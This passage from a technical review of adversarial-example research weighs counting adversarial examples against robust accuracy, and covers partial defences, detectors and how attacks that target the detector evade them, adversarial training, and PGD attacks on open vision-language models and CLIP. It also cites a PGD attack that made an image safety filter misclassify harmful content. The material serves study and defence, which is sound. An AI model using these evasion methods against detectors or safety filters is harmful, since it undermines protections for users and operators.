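The method needs a stopping rule because its cut-off never reaches zero when no adversarial example exists. In a test on MNIST networks, Webb and colleagues stopped once the estimated share fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and recorded it as zero. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, a share of that size would still amount to about 10³⁶⁷¹ adversarial examples. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more than the share when an attacker searches deliberately.

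Wang and colleagues replaced the logit margin with a score that measures how close a point is to known failures in a learned representation. On MNIST, their method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a standard splitting method, which consistently overestimated the failure rate. Webb and colleagues had found no such bias using a different set-up, so the accuracy of splitting seems to depend heavily on the score and the settings.

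The share also depends on which perturbations are considered likely. Most estimates treat every point in the cube as equally likely, but *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) argues that the real distribution is rarely known. To get a conservative estimate, it learns the distribution that makes the network look weakest, within set limits.

Researchers now also use the share to compare and train networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, evaluated 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually improved accuracy under random noise more than methods designed for that purpose, but lowered accuracy on clean images. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this if images misclassified without noise are excluded. The proportion of images classified correctly when clean but incorrectly on more than 1% of noise samples was at least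 2.1% after PGD training, 5.3% with their own method and 15.2% with standard training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains networks to reduce the share defined by Webb and colleagues.

### What each method counts

| Method | What it measures | Where it looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial sparsity | How many values an attacker must control, with noise on the rest | Corners of the cube | A count depends on how the examples are arranged |
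| Multi-attack | How many images one perturbation can redirect | No fixed budget | Says little about the regions around one image |
| Path-finding | Whether images of one class are connected | The whole input space | Checks only sampled points |
| Multi-level splitting | The share of perturbations that succeed | The whole cube | Treats very small shares as zero |

These measures can differ greatly. For the linear classifier with 100 pixels, about one corner in 25,000 is adversarial, but only about two in a trillion random points from inside the cube are, because most points lie much closer to the clean image than the corners do. All of these adversarial examples lie in a single connected region.

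## What does the number of adversarial examples say about security?

An attacker who can compute gradients needs only one adversarial example, and robust, or worst-case, accuracy counts an image as a failure if one exists. On this view, robust accuracy is the right measure of security, and the number of adversarial examples is irrelevant.

Rarity also does little to slow a gradient attack. In the linear example with 100 pixels, only one corner in 25,000 fools the classifier, but FGSM finds the most damaging one directly. Successful perturbations are much rarer on adversarially trained networks, yet Yamamura and colleagues gained little by restarting Auto-PGD on defended networks.

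### A defence that removes 99% of adversarial examples

Olivier and Raj argue for counting adversarial examples by imagining a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as an undefended network's, and researchers would call it broken. Olivier and Raj say robust accuracy therefore favours defences that protect some images completely over those that protect every image partially. They suggest a partial defence could help where perturbations are harder to craft than on research datasets, or could be combined with others that remove different perturbations. Even so, they think accuracy should probably remain the main measure for comparing strong defences.

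It would take many partial defences to remove every adversarial example. If adversarial corners are evenly scattered, the undefended CIFAR-10 network has about 10⁹⁰⁷ of them around a typical vulnerable image. Reducing that number to one would take about 450 independent defences, each removing 99% of the corners the others left.

The defence would slow an attacker who guesses at random. Suppose it reduces the share of random perturbations that fool the classifier from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and a website blocks each user after 10,000 queries. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked would fall from almost 100% to about 10%. But most query-based attacks use each answer to choose the next query, so they usually succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries.

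*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker between these extremes. Its main attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tests a set of candidates and keeps the best. Testing more candidates soon stops helping, because the attack has already used gradients to find the important changes. An attacker without gradients could draw the candidates at random instead, and the share of candidates that help would then matter much more.

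Attackers who rely on transfer need an example that fools both their own model and the target, so removing most of either model's adversarial examples could hinder them. Transfer already fails in some cases. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images with PGD and tried each detector's adversarial images on the other six. Each set of images had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one other detector.

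An attacker who puts a sticker on a physical object controls only part of the image, and can't set exact pixel values because lighting, viewing angle and the camera all change them. The attack survives these changes only if a whole cluster of perturbations works. A defence that removed 99% of the perturbations in every cluster would make most photographs of the sticker harmless. If it removed 99% of the clusters and left the rest intact, the attacker could use one of the remaining clusters. The number of perturbations removed is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much protection the defence gives.

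### Blocking known examples

The simplest way to use a collection of adversarial examples is to block them, but a list of exact images is useless for this because changing a few pixel values by one level each gives a new image that still fools the classifier.

Blocking everything close to a known example doesn't work either. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Paiton and colleagues found at least ten orthogonal attack directions for every image they tested on an undefended network. Two examples made with orthogonal perturbations of length 0.5 are 0.71 apart, but each is 0.5 from the clean image, so a blocked region around the first example large enough to include the second would also include the clean image.

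A network can instead learn what known adversarial examples have in common. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence by Grosse and colleagues that adds an extra class to the classifier and trains it to put adversarial examples there. After training on Carlini-Wagner examples for MNIST, the network recognised 98.5% of new ones made for the original classifier. But when they attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded on every image, and the mean L2 distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The network had learned to recognise one family of adversarial examples, but there were others almost as close to the original images.

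The attacker didn't need the defender's weights. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy of the defended network on half of the data and attacked it. The resulting images fooled a second copy, trained on the other half, 98% of the time, and their mean distance from the originals was 5.3. For undefended networks, the success rate was also 98% and the mean distance was 5.1.

### Detectors trained on one attack

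A detector that catches 99% of adversarial examples resembles Olivier and Raj's hypothetical defence, but the 99% is usually measured on examples from particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested one detector that reads a CIFAR-10 classifier's internal layers. It caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. The best version they could train for Carlini-Wagner examples caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. They then attacked the classifier and detector together and evaded the detector completely, with the mean distance rising from 0.169 to 0.227.

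Some detectors rely on quirks of a particular dataset. In one test, adversarial MNIST digits were statistically unusual because the attacks had changed pixels near the border, which are almost always black in real digits. An attacker can avoid changing those pixels. The same test found no difference between adversarial and real images on CIFAR-10.

Other studies report that detectors generalise well:

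- *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on FGSM alone and reports 99.80% average accuracy on other gradient attacks, including PGD. Most of these are close relatives of FGSM. On a more complex attack called TIPIM, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 84%.
- Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, measure the power a small device uses while it runs a network. They report catching 99.98% of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples with no false alarms, without training on any adversarial examples.

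The second result shows that adversarial examples from different attacks can leave a common trace. But Paul and Zuzak's test of an attacker who knows about the detector was weak. The attacker shrank the perturbation until the detector stopped flagging it, and by then the perturbation no longer fooled the classifier. A stronger attacker would search for a perturbation of the same size that both fools the classifier and produces a normal power reading.

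Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked their own detector directly. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network on PGD examples designed to fool both networks. The detector rejects an image if the second network gives a low probability to the classifier's predicted class. At the chosen threshold, it also rejects about 5% of clean images. The table shows how many of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

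| Dataset | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | Auto-PGD, L∞ 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 56.8% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 37.6% |

Auto-PGD wasn't used in training but did no better than PGD, so the detector isn't limited to one attack algorithm. The L2 attack did much better on the first two datasets, partly because its budget of 3.0 is well above 1.74, the largest L2 distance the L∞ attacks could reach on images of 32 by 32 pixels. That limit is about 5.2 for STL-10 images at their normal size of 96 by 96 pixels, so an L2 budget of 3.0 is tighter there. A detector's success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack's norm and budget and whether the attacker targeted the detector.

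Even if an image has many adversarial examples, an attacker may not be able to find one that evades detection. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector that measures how much a network's output varies under random changes to its units, the detector still caught 60% of their examples. They had to use a different loss function to defeat it.

### Training on one example at a time

Over 200 epochs, with one new example per image in each epoch, adversarial training shows the network 200 adversarial examples for each image, out of a set that may have 10⁹⁰⁰ members. Memorising those 200 would not protect the network against the rest.

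PGD training raised the robust accuracy of Olivier and Raj's ResNet-18 from 0% to 47%, and the images that remained vulnerable had fewer successful perturbations. Each weight update moves the decision boundary for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so correcting one strong example can correct a huge number of weaker ones. The example has to be strong, however, as the collapses in FGSM training show.

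PGD training can leave a milder gap of the same kind. Olivier and Raj trained a ResNet-18 with an L2 budget of 0.5 and found that successful perturbations were rarer at exactly that length than at slightly shorter ones. They suggest that training had removed some perturbations at the full budget but left others inside it. Training still helped well beyond 0.5. At large budgets, where both networks had almost no robust accuracy, sparsity was more than five times higher for the trained network than for the undefended one.

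### Why the adversarial set is so large

If the decision boundary passes through the allowed region, everything on the far side of it is adversarial. In high dimensions, even a small error rate under random noise implies that the boundary is very close. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, gives the relationship for a flat boundary:

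distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate),

where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. For σ = 0.1, this gives:

| L2 distance to the boundary | Error rate under noise |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.37 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1 | about 1 in 10²³ |

On CIFAR-10, this noise typically has an L2 length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary in the first row. Nearly all of that length is in directions that don't lead to the boundary. The noise typically moves the image by only about 0.1 in the one direction that does, whereas a gradient attacker can use the whole budget in that direction.

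The table also shows why a fall in the number of adversarial examples can sound more impressive than it is. Removing 99% of the errors in the first row increases the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.37, which is still within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Doubling the distance from 0.5 to 1 makes errors more than 10¹⁶ times rarer.

Real boundaries aren't exactly flat. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error in another class at a distance of only 0.024.

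Part of the argument holds even if the boundary isn't flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, whatever shape the errors take, at least half of the noisy copies are no farther from an error than the distance the formula gives. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, because any other arrangement with the same error rate puts errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy. But this result is about noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the clean image has an adversarial example nearby.

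Ford and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that they were already close to this limit. A developer would therefore have to make errors under noise much rarer to keep them farther from noisy images, which is hard. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

They conclude that a model that makes errors under ordinary noise is not secure against an attacker. But a model that withstands noise can still be insecure. The network that Robey and colleagues trained to withstand random noise had almost no accuracy under PGD. Testing with noise is more useful for exposing bad defences, since several defences that had only masked their gradients made as many errors under noise as undefended networks did.

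### How resolution affects targeted attacks

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested whether larger images are easier to attack. They shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them. The three tasks were to identify vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes (Food-30) and the AI generator that made an image (ResynthDB).

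For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of correctly classified images. Between the smallest and largest sizes, this fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. Taking square roots converts it to the typical change per value:

| Dataset | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
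|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change to each value shrank, but the total L2 length grew because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Larger images are therefore easier to attack if the measure is how visible the change is, but not if the attacker has a fixed L2 budget. (Tanay and Griffin saw no such fall with their enlarged digits, which contained no extra detail.)

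Targeted attacks also needed smaller changes at higher resolutions. The next table shows the ratio of the mean squared change for a targeted attack, averaged over target classes, to that for an untargeted attack.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

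Choosing which wrong class the network should output made the perturbation 1.95 times as long in L2 distance on small VegSeed images and 1.50 times as long on large ones. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 1.89 to 1.62 as image size increased. On ResynthDB, it fell and then rose, ending at 1.97. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical error at very small perturbations. Another possible reason is that the most robust ResynthDB network had a different architecture at 400 by 400 than at the smaller sizes. For the hardest target class, the ratio in the table's units fell from 6.25 to 3.15 on VegSeed and from 5.46 to 4.41 on Food-30, but stayed at about 6.5 on ResynthDB.

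They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the extra distance needed for a targeted attack should become negligible relative to the length of an untargeted perturbation as images grow. If every class occupies at least a share V of the space of possible images, reaching a chosen class takes an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π). For V = 0.001, this is about 1.5 at any resolution. If the typical change per value stays fixed, the length of an untargeted perturbation grows with the square root of the number of values, so the extra 1.5 becomes small in comparison.

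The proof assumes that the images of each class are spread widely over the space, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. Each class filled a tiny part of the space, and its share shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew. With the measured figures, earlier bounds of this kind give a negative lower limit for the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because a probability can't be below zero. The experiments support the trend on two of the three datasets, but its cause remains unknown.

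### Do gradient attacks work on vision-language models?

Vision-language models take both images and text as input, and many can answer questions about a picture. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs.

| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
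|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

These drops don't show that the models are robust, even though they are small compared with those for image classifiers. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, yet LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly. Either the models can guess many answers without the picture, or the attack was weak. The attack took only five steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. Llama's accuracy also rose at some larger budgets, which wouldn't happen with a perfect attack, and its clean accuracy was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for the full dataset. Fox and colleagues also cite Meta's test of a safety filter for images, in which PGD at 8/255 raised the rate of misclassified harmful content from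 21% to 70%.

Newer results show that the image encoders in such models remain easy to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a classifier built on the encoder from CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. It was the easiest undefended network to fool on VegSeed at every resolution. At 400 by 400 pixels, a typical change of 0.1 levels per value fooled it on 90% of images, although rounding to whole levels could undo many changes that small. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also attacked three CLIP-style models with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and concluded that these models remain vulnerable.

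All of these models have public weights, so anyone can compute their gradients. Developers of the strongest commercial models generally keep the weights private, so outside attackers have to query the model or transfer adversarial examples from other models.

### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that criminals use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that "Real attackers don't compute gradients", and according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify a single attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that outsiders can't get a deployed detector's gradients, and that simple changes made without knowing or querying the model are more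 practical.

Catalogues of "real-world" attacks don't settle whether adversarial examples are a security threat in practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals.

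The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a victim may never notice a successful evasion or learn how the attacker found it. The argument about access also doesn't apply to products built on open models, or to attackers who can train a good copy of the model.

If most real attackers make changes blindly, the share of changes that succeed matters more to them than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But we can't infer how often these attackers succeed from the shares measured for images. Those measurements only cover changes that keep each pixel within 8 levels of its value in the clean image, while an intruder can change network traffic in any way that keeps the attack working.
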